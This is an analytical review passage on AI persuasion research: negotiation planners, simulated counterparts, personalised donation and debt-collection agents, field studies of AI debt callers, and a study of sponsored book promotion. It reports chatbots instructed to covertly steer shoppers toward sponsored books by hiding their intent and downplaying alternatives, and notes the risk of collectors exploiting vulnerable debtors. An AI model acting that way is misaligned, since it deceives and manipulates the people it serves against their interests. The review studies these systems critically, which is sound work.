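GAIA came first on every measure. In haggling, it closed about six more deals than TRIP across the 188 test cases. If failed talks scored zero, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the two systems closed deals on about the same terms, averaging 0.60 for GAIA and 0.59 for TRIP.

The counterpart in these tests was a language model without a planner. In a separate test on hate speech, the resisters had planners of different quality. GAIA changed the stance of 60 per cent of weak resisters, 56 per cent of medium ones and 49 per cent of tough ones, compared with 58, 52 and 44 per cent for TRIP. GAIA's lead therefore grew from 2 percentage points against weak resisters to 5 against tough ones. But "tough" means that the resister's planner was better at predicting the strategies in annotated dialogues, which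 is only an indirect sign of how hard the resister is to persuade. Unlike the other systems, GAIA had also trained against resisters built in this way.

Wang and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Deals | Hateful stance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAIA | 0.693 | 0.643 |
| Without the five-step reasoning | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| With a single resister in training | 0.665 | 0.633 |
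| With a resister that has no planner | 0.636 | 0.592 |
| Without the equilibrium test | 0.672 | 0.620 |

The resister's planner mattered most. Without it, GAIA closed fewer deals than TRIP. The other parts each added between one and three percentage points.

GAIA has no fact-checking step. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, it tells a hater that FBI data show similar crime rates among Muslims and other religious groups.

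### Is haggling zero-sum?

A zero-sum game describes how a buyer and seller divide the gain from a sale, but not a failed negotiation, in which both lose out. GAIA's rewards treat failure quite differently. The table applies them to the bicycle, with deals reached in turn 4 and failure at the 12-turn limit.

| Outcome | GAIA's buyer | GAIA's seller | Real buyer's gain | Real seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
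| Deal at 130 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 30 | 10 |
| Deal at 150 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 30 |
| Deal at 160 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 40 |
| No deal | −2.10 | 2.10 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated seller gets seven times as much reward when negotiations collapse as when it sells at its own target price, whereas a real seller would prefer the sale. This reward rule fits donations better, since someone who does not want to give loses nothing when the persuader fails.

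This also limits how useful the equilibrium's guarantee is. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, because no opponent can do more harm than one whose only aim is to make the persuader lose. A persuader prepared for that opponent may be too cautious with an ordinary seller, who also wants a deal, and may, for example, pay too much to keep the negotiation from breaking down.

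Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They used the game with books, hats and balls and gave each player the reward

*X* + *λY*

where *X* is the player's own score and *Y* the partner's. With *λ* = 1 the players share a goal, with *λ* = 0 each cares only about its own score, and with *λ* = −1 the game is zero-sum. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each of up to ten rounds, and after each round it trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

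With *λ* = 0, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. With *λ* = 1, its score with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6. In the zero-sum version, it learned to reach agreements with itself, but early trials suggested that it would routinely fail to reach them with people. It also failed to improve against GPT-4.

Theory suggests that this kind of training will run into trouble because, as Liao and colleagues note, communication is useless between fully rational players in a zero-sum game. Each side would do best to ignore anything the other would benefit from saying, so talking would be pointless if haggling were really zero-sum.

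Their experiment is only indirect evidence about GAIA, because GAIA trains a small planner and leaves the language model unchanged. Most of GPT-3.5's progress also came from learning to follow the rules and submit matching proposals, and the researchers saw little sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. When *λ* was 0, the rate at which it reached agreement with people rose from 13 to 77 per cent.

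### How simulated persuasion data are made

Developers also use simulated people to generate conversations for training other models. *MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Chinese internet company Baidu built to train sales agents when it has no customer conversations to train them on. One program plays customers, a second tries to sell to them, and a third evaluates the conversations and rewrites the seller's instructions.

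Each customer has a profile with details such as age, income and health. Adding a zodiac sign or a Myers-Briggs personality type made the customers more varied. To measure this, the researchers had a model label the customer's attitude in every turn with one of 16 states, from refusal to acceptance, and calculated how unpredictable the changes were. On a scale from 0 to 2.77, the score rose from 1.30 to 1.76 with zodiac signs and to 1.81 with personality types. The score does not measure realism, since real customers do not necessarily behave like the stereotype of their star sign.

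The designers have to decide how easily the simulated customers give in. The customers tend to refuse if the instructions do not define acceptance clearly, and the conversation can go off course if the seller overwhelms them. MADS therefore presets a limit on the acceptance rate. A success rate from such a simulation partly reflects how persuadable the designers made the customers.

Li and colleagues trained small models on simulated insurance sales and tested them on MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to get money from another. Training raised Mistral-7B's success rate from 14 to 30 per cent and that of Baidu's ERNIE-Lite from 18 to 30. GPT-4o scored 36 per cent without this training, although the paper also cites an OpenAI report in which GPT-4o scored 1 per cent on the same test. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different simulated targets or settings,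 which would mean that this choice affected the scores far more than the training did.

In live insurance sales, the share of customers who converted was 1.83 per cent with the old system and 2.24 per cent with the new one, in a comparison based on 80,000 samples. Such evidence from people making real decisions is rare. But the new system was also a single model that handled speech directly, while the old one combined a text agent with a speech generator, so the gain may owe as much to a smoother voice as to the simulated data.

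Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication is All You Need*, use a longer production line. Two GPT-3.5 agents argue, for instance about whether to pick flowers in a cemetery. Other agents then:

- send back replies that are incomplete, repetitive or off the topic
- delete polite phrases such as "I understand your concerns"
- score from 0 to 1 how far each speaker's view has shifted
- check that each shift follows from the argument before it, and decide when to stop
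- smooth the finished text

The deletions are necessary because the agents tend to agree with each other and soften their arguments until little persuasion is left. The simulated counterpart's resistance therefore comes partly from this editing.

Two people per sentence tried to tell the agents' sentences from human paraphrases of them. Both were right in 29 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that the sentences are well formed, but not whether a real person would have made the same argument or yielded to it, because the human versions only paraphrased the agents' sentences. The opinion shifts in the data are scores that one model gave to what other models wrote.

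### Do simulated counterparts behave like people?

Zhang and colleagues defend their simulated users by having two annotators compare single replies from simulated and real users. The annotators found the simulated replies more natural in 45 per cent of cases and less natural in 18 per cent. Zhang and colleagues treat this as proof of reliability, but a good simulated user should be hard to tell from a real one, and a consistent preference for either suggests that they differ. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) also checked its simulator for donation and emotional-support dialogues by asking three annotators whether conversations looked human, but a simulated donor can pass this test and still agree to donate far too often.

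Direct comparisons of how people and simulated users behave were still scarce in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) later compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely frustrated or unclear. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users also gave more favourable feedback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research that also finds role-playing models predictable and cooperative.

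Those tasks were collaborative. An over-cooperative counterpart could do more damage in persuasion, because the persuader is supposed to learn to overcome resistance. Instructions to resist, like those in TRIP and GAIA, may partly correct this problem, but they could also produce the wrong kind of resistance. In Lewis and colleagues' study, human players walked away from deals that would have given them points, and training against a simulated partner had not prepared the program for that.

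In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that a simulated counterpart can reverse the ranking of two persuaders. The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Two of those four would persuade it, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to select which facts to reveal.

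In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but when it had to find them out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. In the second experiment, people played the program's role, and in the third, the targets were people acting on their own views. o3 did better than the human persuaders in both, significantly so when it could see the target's knowledge and values.

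Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people by other means, such as rhetoric, that could not sway the program. Tests against a strictly rational simulated counterpart would therefore have underestimated o3's effect on people, whereas tests against an over-cooperative one exaggerate a persuader's success. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct simulated success rates by subtracting a fixed amount.

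GAIA's human evaluation does not settle how far its results carry over from simulations to real people. Five annotators chatted with GAIA, TRIP and PPDPP about the items in the haggling test set. Five other volunteers read the transcripts and judged the persuasion successful in 59 per cent of GAIA's conversations, 54 per cent of TRIP's and 48 per cent of PPDPP's. This ranking matches the simulations, but the volunteers were not the ones being persuaded, and the annotators were not selling anything of their own. The simulated sellers and donors also ran on the outdated GPT-3.5, and the simulated haters ran on an uncensored version of Llama 3.

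One alternative is to build the simulated person around explicit beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measured how 171 people's views changed in conversations with language models. Its simulator breaks each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, updates a network of linked beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then writes a reply. Researchers can see which claim changed which belief, which they can't do with role-playing models, and compare the change with the one measured in people.

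## Personalisation: what the system knows about the person and what that adds

Training against varied simulated people prepares a persuader for many kinds of counterpart. Personalisation goes further by fitting the choice or wording of a move to the individual. Wang and colleagues, who collected the PersuasionForGood dialogues, cite the elaboration likelihood model from psychology as a reason to expect this to work. According to this theory, people engage with a message when they have the motivation and ability to think it through. A message that connects with how someone already sees the world should raise that motivation much more than just adding the person's name.

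### Where the information comes from

| Source | What the program receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated profile | Age, values, budget, or the person's opinion and their reasons for it | The argument and the type of appeal |
| Inference from the conversation | Estimated personality scores, or signs of anger or worry | The strategy and the tone |
| Past behaviour | Purchases, missed payments, or reactions to earlier appeals | The offer and the strategy |
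| Memory of earlier chats | Objections, promises and life events | The opening, the arguments to skip and the size of the request |

The phone-selling agent from 2022 used a stated profile of the person and earned extra reward when its appeal matched that profile. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (2024), Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues cite earlier research on persuasion profiles, which combine questionnaire answers with measures of how a person has behaved. The trade agent TACTIC keeps a memory of earlier deals.

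None of the systems described below remembers earlier chats with a person. A charity's system that did could drop an argument that failed last month, or avoid asking for a donation from someone who had just lost their job. It could also act on outdated information.

### One holiday, two sales pitches

Priya, Dudhate and colleagues (2025), in *We Argue to Agree*, created a collection of negotiations between travel agents and travellers. In one example, an agent offers a holiday package for $53,788. The generic pitch lists the accommodation, meals and transport. The personalised one, for a traveller who likes both famous sights and hidden gems, promises guided tours of landmarks and places off the beaten track. An agent could also word the offer for two of the buying styles in the collection:

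- Quality comes first: "For $53,788, you would have premium accommodation, fine dining and private transport."
- The budget comes first: "The $53,788 includes your accommodation, meals and transport, so you can plan for those costs in advance."

An agent can offer two travellers the same package and use their profiles only to choose which features to emphasise. It can also use the profiles to change the offer. For example, it might suggest a cheaper package to one traveller or quote the other a higher price.

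Each traveller in the collection has one of three buying styles, one of ten sets of travel preferences (such as "Thrill Seeker" or "Beach Lover") and an agreeable or disagreeable way of arguing. A program first plans the sequence of moves and prices, and Google's Gemini 1.5 then writes the sentences. After filtering, 8,687 conversations remained. The agent's price follows a formula:

new price = traveller's offer + (agent's last price − traveller's offer) × e^(−*ck*)

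Here *k* is the turn and *c* sets how fast the agent concedes. If the agent asks for 1,000 and the traveller offers 800, the agent's price in turn 1 falls to 981 when *c* is 0.1 and to 921 when *c* is 0.5. The formula does not include the quality of the arguments, so a model trained on the collection can learn to match its words to a profile but not whether doing so gets a better price.

Priya and colleagues tested several language models on this material. The results for Vicuna, a small open model, were:

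| Version | Replies that fit the profile | Overlap with the reference reply (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no profile | 31% | 0.20 |
| No extra training, profile supplied | 37% | 0.25 |
| Trained on the collection | 57% | 0.34 |
| Trained with profiles, package details and types of move | 79% | 0.43 |

The first two rows show that the profile alone has a modest effect. The last version adds three kinds of information at once, so its lead can't be credited to personality. It also had to work out the profile from the conversation, which models trained this way did correctly about half the time. All the travellers were fictional, and none of these measures records whether anyone would have booked.

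### Estimating personality and imagining other conversations

Zeng and colleagues, at the Japanese laboratory KDDI Research and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to infer personality during the conversation. Their 2024 method has four parts:

1. A neural network reads one exchange and estimates the listener's "Big Five" scores: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
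2. A second network learns from PersuasionForGood how a listener with those scores tends to reply.
3. The researchers replace the persuader's real message with another from the collection, and the second network generates the reply the listener might have given. This is counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if something had been different. Repeating it produces 100 alternative versions of the data.
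4. A deep Q-network, the type of learning program used in the phone agent, learns which message to choose at each point. Its reward is the donation that another network predicts from the whole conversation.

The second part learns the function

*sₜ₊₁* = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *Lₜ*, *εₜ₊₁*)

where *sₜ* is what the listener has just written, *aₜ* is the persuader's message, *Lₜ* is the estimated personality and *ε* stands for everything unobserved. Each message is a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so the imagined replies are not sentences that anyone could read.

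A year later, in *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion*, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a search for cause and effect among the strategies in the dialogues and used the results to choose the replacement messages. They also tried quantile regression as a second way of generating replies. The table gives predicted total donations.

| Test | Without personality | With personality |
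|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | $453 | $507 |
| 2025, 300 dialogues, original generator | $574 | $753 |
| 2025, 300 dialogues, quantile regression | $698 | $698 |
| 2025, all dialogues, original generator | $1,958 | $3,009 |
| 2025, all dialogues, quantile regression | $2,758 | $2,905 |

The benefit of using personality ranges from nothing to more than 50 per cent, depending on which network simulates the replies. Choosing strategies better, without using personality, also did as well as the 2024 method. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) reports a predicted total of $509 for a version that takes this approach.

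The larger predicted totals are not believable as donations. A total of $3,009 over 1,017 dialogues is $2.96 per dialogue, while the real participants gave an average of $0.35 and, according to a later paper from the same group, were paid $2. Zeng, Dong and colleagues defend the predictions by showing that the network's total for the real conversations is close to the actual total. But this doesn't show that the network is accurate for imagined conversations, and a program that always picks the message with the highest predicted value will tend to pick messages whose value the network overestimates.

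The personality estimates are also puzzling, because they became less accurate with more conversation, which should reveal more about a person. In the 2024 study, the network explained 83 per cent of the variation in people's scores from a single exchange, but only 64 per cent from two and 32 per cent from eight. One possible explanation is that exchanges from the same dialogue appeared in both the training and the test data, which would let the network recognise individuals instead of estimating their personalities.

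In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) built a program closer to a working chatbot. It chooses among 27 types of move, then finds a suitable sentence in PersuasionForGood. After every exchange, it updates an 81-number description of the listener, which covers values and decision style as well as the Big Five. The language model Mistral-7B plays the donor.

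The reward combines agreement, the size of the donation and a penalty for changes of mind, which are common. Wang and colleagues found that of 236 people in PersuasionForGood who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised.

Versions that used the personality estimate generally received more predicted reward over 240 simulated dialogues, but the networks that predict the reward are weak. On real dialogues, they explained 16 per cent of the variation in donations, 6 per cent in changes of mind and 1 per cent in agreement. The simulated donor is also unconvincing. In the paper's sample dialogue, it is enthusiastic from its first reply and later asks the persuader a question that the persuader would normally ask: "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The system labels this as the donor naming an amount.

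### DebtGPT and different kinds of debtor

Debt collectors have to adapt their tone as well as their arguments. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes real debtors. One responds to a warning about credit records with "I don't care", and another tells the collector to go ahead and sue. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, used 1,000 such conversations to create 11,000 artificial debtors. Each has finances, a personality, a level of legal and financial knowledge, and a life story, such as losing a job. The earlier test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues modelled only the finances.

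DebtGPT is a version of Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained to choose replies that work well over the rest of the conversation. Suppose a debtor has just said "sue me":

1. The model writes several replies. One might cite the contract, and another might acknowledge the debtor's stress and ask what they could manage this month.
2. A second language model scores the replies for respect, openness and feasibility. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the order can affect its scores.
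3. A simulated debtor continues the conversation from each of the best replies. The outcome earns points for how good the agreement is for the creditor and how well the collector treated the debtor.
4. Training makes the replies that led to better outcomes more likely.

DebtGPT isn't given the debtor's personality profile, so it has to adapt to what the debtor writes, using what it learned from thousands of simulated people.

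| Collector | Talks ending in agreement | Share of all debt covered by agreements | Debtor satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 73.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 |
| DebtGPT | 84.1% | 79.5% | 7.29 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.5% | 7.02 |

DebtGPT did better than every other open model tested but reached fewer agreements than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. It improved on Qwen3 by reaching more agreements rather than by conceding less. The agreements covered about 95 per cent of the debt both before and after training.

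Results varied greatly with the type of debtor:

| Debtor | Share of debtors | Talks ending in agreement | Plans affordable in the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 6% | 86% | 99.6% |
| Helpless | 25% | 80% | 90.7% |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65% | 95.6% |
| Confrontational | 38% | 53% | 97.4% |

These figures appear to be averages over all 16 collectors, because the overall agreement rate of 65 per cent matches the collectors' average and is far below DebtGPT's 84 per cent. They show that debtors differ, but not that DebtGPT handles the differences better than other models. Testing that would require comparing DebtGPT with a version trained on only one kind of debtor, as Zhang and colleagues did for TRIP.

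The helpless debtors agreed readily, but 9 per cent of their plans were unaffordable, the highest share of any group. They may have less money. Still, a collector that learns to recognise helplessness could offer these debtors easier terms, or it could exploit their vulnerability to get them to sign quickly. DebtGPT's reward includes a language model's score of how the debtor was treated, but the agreement part measures only what is good for the creditor.

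### Which donors gave, and after which appeals

Unlike these simulations, PersuasionForGood involved real people and real money. Wang and colleagues analysed 252 of the people being persuaded and found that older people were more likely to donate, as were those who scored high on agreeableness, caring for others, benevolence and a rational style of decision-making. These findings could help a fundraiser decide whom to ask, but they don't show what to say to them.

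To personalise its appeals, a persuader needs to know which ones work better on some people than on others. Emotional appeals had no clear effect overall but were associated with more donations among extraverts. Logical appeals and personal questions were associated with more donations among people high in neuroticism. Asking agreeable people whether they knew the charity was associated with fewer donations.

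These links are better treated as leads to follow up than as rules, for two reasons. First, the researchers compared five personality traits with ten strategies, and two or three of those 50 comparisons would look significant by chance. More than that did, but chance could still account for some of them. Second, the human persuaders chose their strategies as they talked, so the listener's attitude may have influenced the appeal, rather than the appeal influencing the attitude. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for one strategy, since people who have already decided to give are likely to ask how.

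An earlier study of political and social arguments, which the donation study cites, found that emotional arguments were more convincing to people with different traits, namely conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness. The donation data point in the same direction for all three traits, but the effects are not statistically significant.

### Does personal data change minds?

Two experiments on opinions gave a persuader personal data for some participants and withheld it for others. Their results seem to conflict.

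*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a social or political question online with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than with a human who lacked them, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 26 to 161 per cent. When the personalised GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time.

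Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger study, later published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tested three ways of using personal data:

- adding the person's initial rating, and their own explanation of it, to the prompt
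- training the model on persuasive conversations labelled with that information plus nine facts such as age, gender and party
- using all these data in a reward model, a second model that predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will persuade the person most

Together, these methods added 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, so personal data increased the effect by roughly a twentieth.

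To make the two experiments comparable, the last column below estimates how often a person given the first treatment would end up agreeing more than a person given the second, where 50 per cent means no difference. The estimates for Hackenburg and colleagues' results assume that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. Halving that figure would raise the estimate for personal data only to 51 per cent.

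| Comparison | Published effect | How often the first persuades more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data, against a human without it | odds 81% higher | 64% |
| Personal data, against none | 0.43 points | 50.5% |
| Reward model on commercial models, against none | 0.63 points | 50.7% |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 points | 51.8% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 points | 52.6% |
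| Reward model on open models, against none | 2.32 points | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against the August 2024 version | 3.50 points | 53.9% |

Personal data added less than anything else in the table, although the reward model added hardly more on commercial models. The most effective prompt, which told the model to give facts and evidence, worked better than prompts based on storytelling or on the listener's moral values. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The facts-and-evidence prompt also made the newer GPT-4o less accurate, with 62 per cent of its claims rated accurate compared with 78 per cent under other prompts.

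### Why the two experiments differ

Much of the gap comes from what each study compared. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares people with GPT-4 that had personal data, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has without the data. GPT-4 without the data did not do significantly better than people. That suggests the data helped, but one result being significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two differ. With 900 people divided among 12 conditions, the experiment could not measure the data's effect precisely.

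Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuaders with and without data about the person, but even those without it could learn about the person during the conversation. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, long enough for someone to mention their job, their worries and their main objection. The 0.43 points are therefore the effect of adding the data to a conversation, not the full effect of adapting to the person.

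Personalisation also adds less when generic arguments are already strong. A striking fact about housing costs may persuade both tenants and owners. If a model can produce 25 factual claims in one conversation, some are likely to suit the listener even if the model knows nothing about that person. Salvi and colleagues used an older model, which may have benefited more from a profile.

Poor data could also explain why the gain is small, since age and party are rough guides to what will persuade someone. But the gain was still small when Hackenburg and colleagues also supplied people's own explanations of their views, which are much more relevant. They didn't test personality scores, purchase records or notes from earlier conversations. Their participants also met the persuader in a research setting, with no relationship built up over months.

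The topic may matter most. In these experiments, the position to argue for was fixed, so personal data could change only the argument, whereas a shop assistant can also use it to change the recommendation. Knowing that a customer takes a lot of photographs may lead the assistant to recommend a phone that suits them better, which takes less persuasion.

### What remains untested when money is at stake

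Participants in the two opinion experiments lost nothing by changing their minds. Participants in PersuasionForGood could lose money, but the persuaders were people, and the researchers did not test messages tailored to the listener. Zeng and colleagues report predicted donations, Priya and colleagues use fictional holidays, and DebtGPT has negotiated only with simulated debtors. Yang, Tang and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment on personalised debt collection, but their own system has not been tested in the field.

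None of these studies therefore compares what people pay when a program has their personal data with what others pay when the same program doesn't. We can't infer that difference from the small effect on political opinions, because personal data can cost a buyer money without making any argument more persuasive. In the bicycle example, the buyer gained 10 from a sale at 150. If her purchase history shows that she would pay up to 160, the seller can hold out for 159, which reduces her gain to 1 without changing her opinion of the bicycle.

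## How well such systems persuade people who have something to lose

In a few studies, real people stood to lose money or miss a better choice if they gave in to a persuader, and the results were mixed. An automated debt collector did clearly worse than human callers, but chatbots that promoted books did much better than a search page, and chatbots that asked for donations did much better than professional fundraisers.

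### Phone calls to late borrowers

The largest study, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), analysed records of more than 22 million late debts from April 2021 to November 2022 at an online lender in China. The lender charges most customers 24 per cent a year, the legal maximum. It starts phoning borrowers on the second day after a missed loan payment, using both human and AI callers, and both try to get the borrower to promise to pay.

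The lender leaves nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI callers permanently, while human callers take over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at 300 yuan is likely due to the type of caller. Choi and colleagues applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to more than a million debts of between 100 and 500 yuan.

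AI callers also handled about 80 per cent of the debts just above the 300-yuan line on days 2 and 3, and about 60 per cent on days 4 and 5, so the early figures understate the difference between AI and human callers. From day 6, the method compares borrowers who heard only from AI with borrowers who now heard only from people, though most of the second group had started with AI.

The lender also ran a randomised trial. Each month it picked 10 per cent of the larger debts at random. AI callers handled half of these on days 2 to 5 before people took over, and people handled the other half throughout. The trial covered borrowers who were late for the second time, because human callers always handle a borrower's first late payment.

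The table shows how much less the lender had recovered from the AI group, in percentage points of the overdue payment. Money that arrived later counts for slightly less.

| Time since the due date | AI permanently (debts near 300 yuan) | AI for four days, then people (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Day 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| One year | 5 | 0.7 |

In the trial, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5, the last day before people took over, and fell to 2 points by day 10. The remaining gap, caused by four days of automated calls, is only about 1 per cent of the money, but it hardly shrank over almost a year of human calls.

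Hearing first from AI also made borrowers more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers who had heard only from people, 60 per cent missed their next monthly payment. The share was 2.3 percentage points higher among those who had first heard from AI, and a year later they were still 1.3 percentage points more likely to miss a payment.

To check whether any weak start has lasting effects, not just a first call from an AI, Choi and colleagues looked at two other kinds. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those who first spoke to an inexperienced caller repaid 1.1 points less. Both gaps closed within days. However, they were much smaller to begin with than the gap for an AI caller, and the researchers concede that an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting harm.

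### Why the AI callers recovered less

Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up within ten seconds whether the caller was an AI or a person. But among the first calls that borrowers answered, AI conversations were 31 seconds shorter than human ones after adjustment for the time of day, and they were 21 percentage points less likely to produce a promise to pay.

Promises also seemed to mean less when made to an AI caller. Borrowers who made a promise to an AI caller were 13 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to one and promised nothing. With human callers, the difference was 25 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. The data can't prove this, because borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promise a machine may differ from those who promise a person.

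Some of the human callers' advantage came from outside the conversation. On day 2, they phoned each borrower 29 per cent more often. They were also much more likely to phone the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, which puts social pressure on the borrower. In April 2022 the lender stopped all calls to these contacts before day 5, and the gap over the first four days of delinquency fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. This pressure may therefore have accounted for part of the original gap, although other things could have changed at the same time.

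The AI was primitive by current standards. It sorted what the borrower said into one of seven categories and answered with prepared lines in an obviously synthetic voice. It might tell borrowers who were short of money to borrow from family or friends. Borrowers who asked for more time got only until the end of the day. The program had no category for shouting or complaints about the calls, so it responded to them by moving on to its closing words. The lender introduced all six versions in the study before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

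A current language model could hold a longer conversation, answer unexpected objections and speak in a more natural voice, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over. But borrowers might still make weaker promises to it. If their promises were weaker because they knew they were talking to a machine, a more fluent machine would have the same problem as long as people recognised it. Upgrades during the study offer limited evidence. The fourth version recovered 3 points more than the first over the first five days, but Choi and colleagues found no sign that it did less lasting damage.

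### Sponsored books

A debt collector asks for money that the borrower already owes. A shopping assistant can cause a less visible loss by steering people away from the product they would otherwise have chosen. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. A program randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. Because the choice was random, sponsored books matched readers as well as the others did, on average.

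The researchers tested five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

- **Search with placement:** an ordinary search page put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten, without saying so.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first in a row of suggestions but described it neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the layout was the same, but the chatbot's instructions told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
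- **Disclosed persuasion:** the chatbot persuaded as before, but people received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people and to keep them from noticing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

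| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20 per cent of their choices would have been sponsored books. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share of sponsored choices, raising it by about 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

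Most people did not notice the chatbot's bias. Only 22 per cent reported any when it persuaded openly, and 15 per cent when it hid its intent. Those who did notice usually identified the books it favoured. Hiding its intent made the bias harder to detect but also made the chatbot less persuasive, because it stopped using some of its more obvious techniques.

The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every case and often linked them to what the person had said they liked. They also added caveats to other books or described them briefly and flatly. In Salvi and colleagues' analysis, this treatment of the alternatives was more closely associated with people choosing the sponsored book than anything the chatbots did to promote it. Because the chatbots chose their own techniques in each conversation, the association does not establish which ones worked. A shopper who checks every claim about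 the recommended book could still miss this steering, because it depends on what the chatbot left out about the others.

It is unclear whether disclosure reduces sponsored choices. The warning and label together lowered them by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The comparison is also weaker because it spans two rounds of recruitment a few weeks apart. A firmer finding is that more than half of the people who were warned still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share with the neutral chatbot.

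#### What did the shoppers lose?

To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After learning which books had been sponsored, people could choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and 3 points with the neutral chatbot. The 1-point fall with search was not significant.

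The test doesn't quite support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots created genuine conviction. It measures whether the book is worth more than a dollar to the person, and someone can value it that much while still preferring the book they would have picked without the sales talk. The stakes were also low, since more than 60 per cent of people preferred a dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Steering someone between two books they value at less than a dollar is presumably easier than steering them between two phones or two mortgages.

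The choice was real to the participants, who expected to receive the book. The researchers discovered only after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver e-books, so they paid out the retail price instead. Participants could not look up reviews during the task, an easy defence in ordinary shopping. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote books that suited the customer, and might do better than a chatbot that had to sell a random one.

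### A quiz with money on the answers

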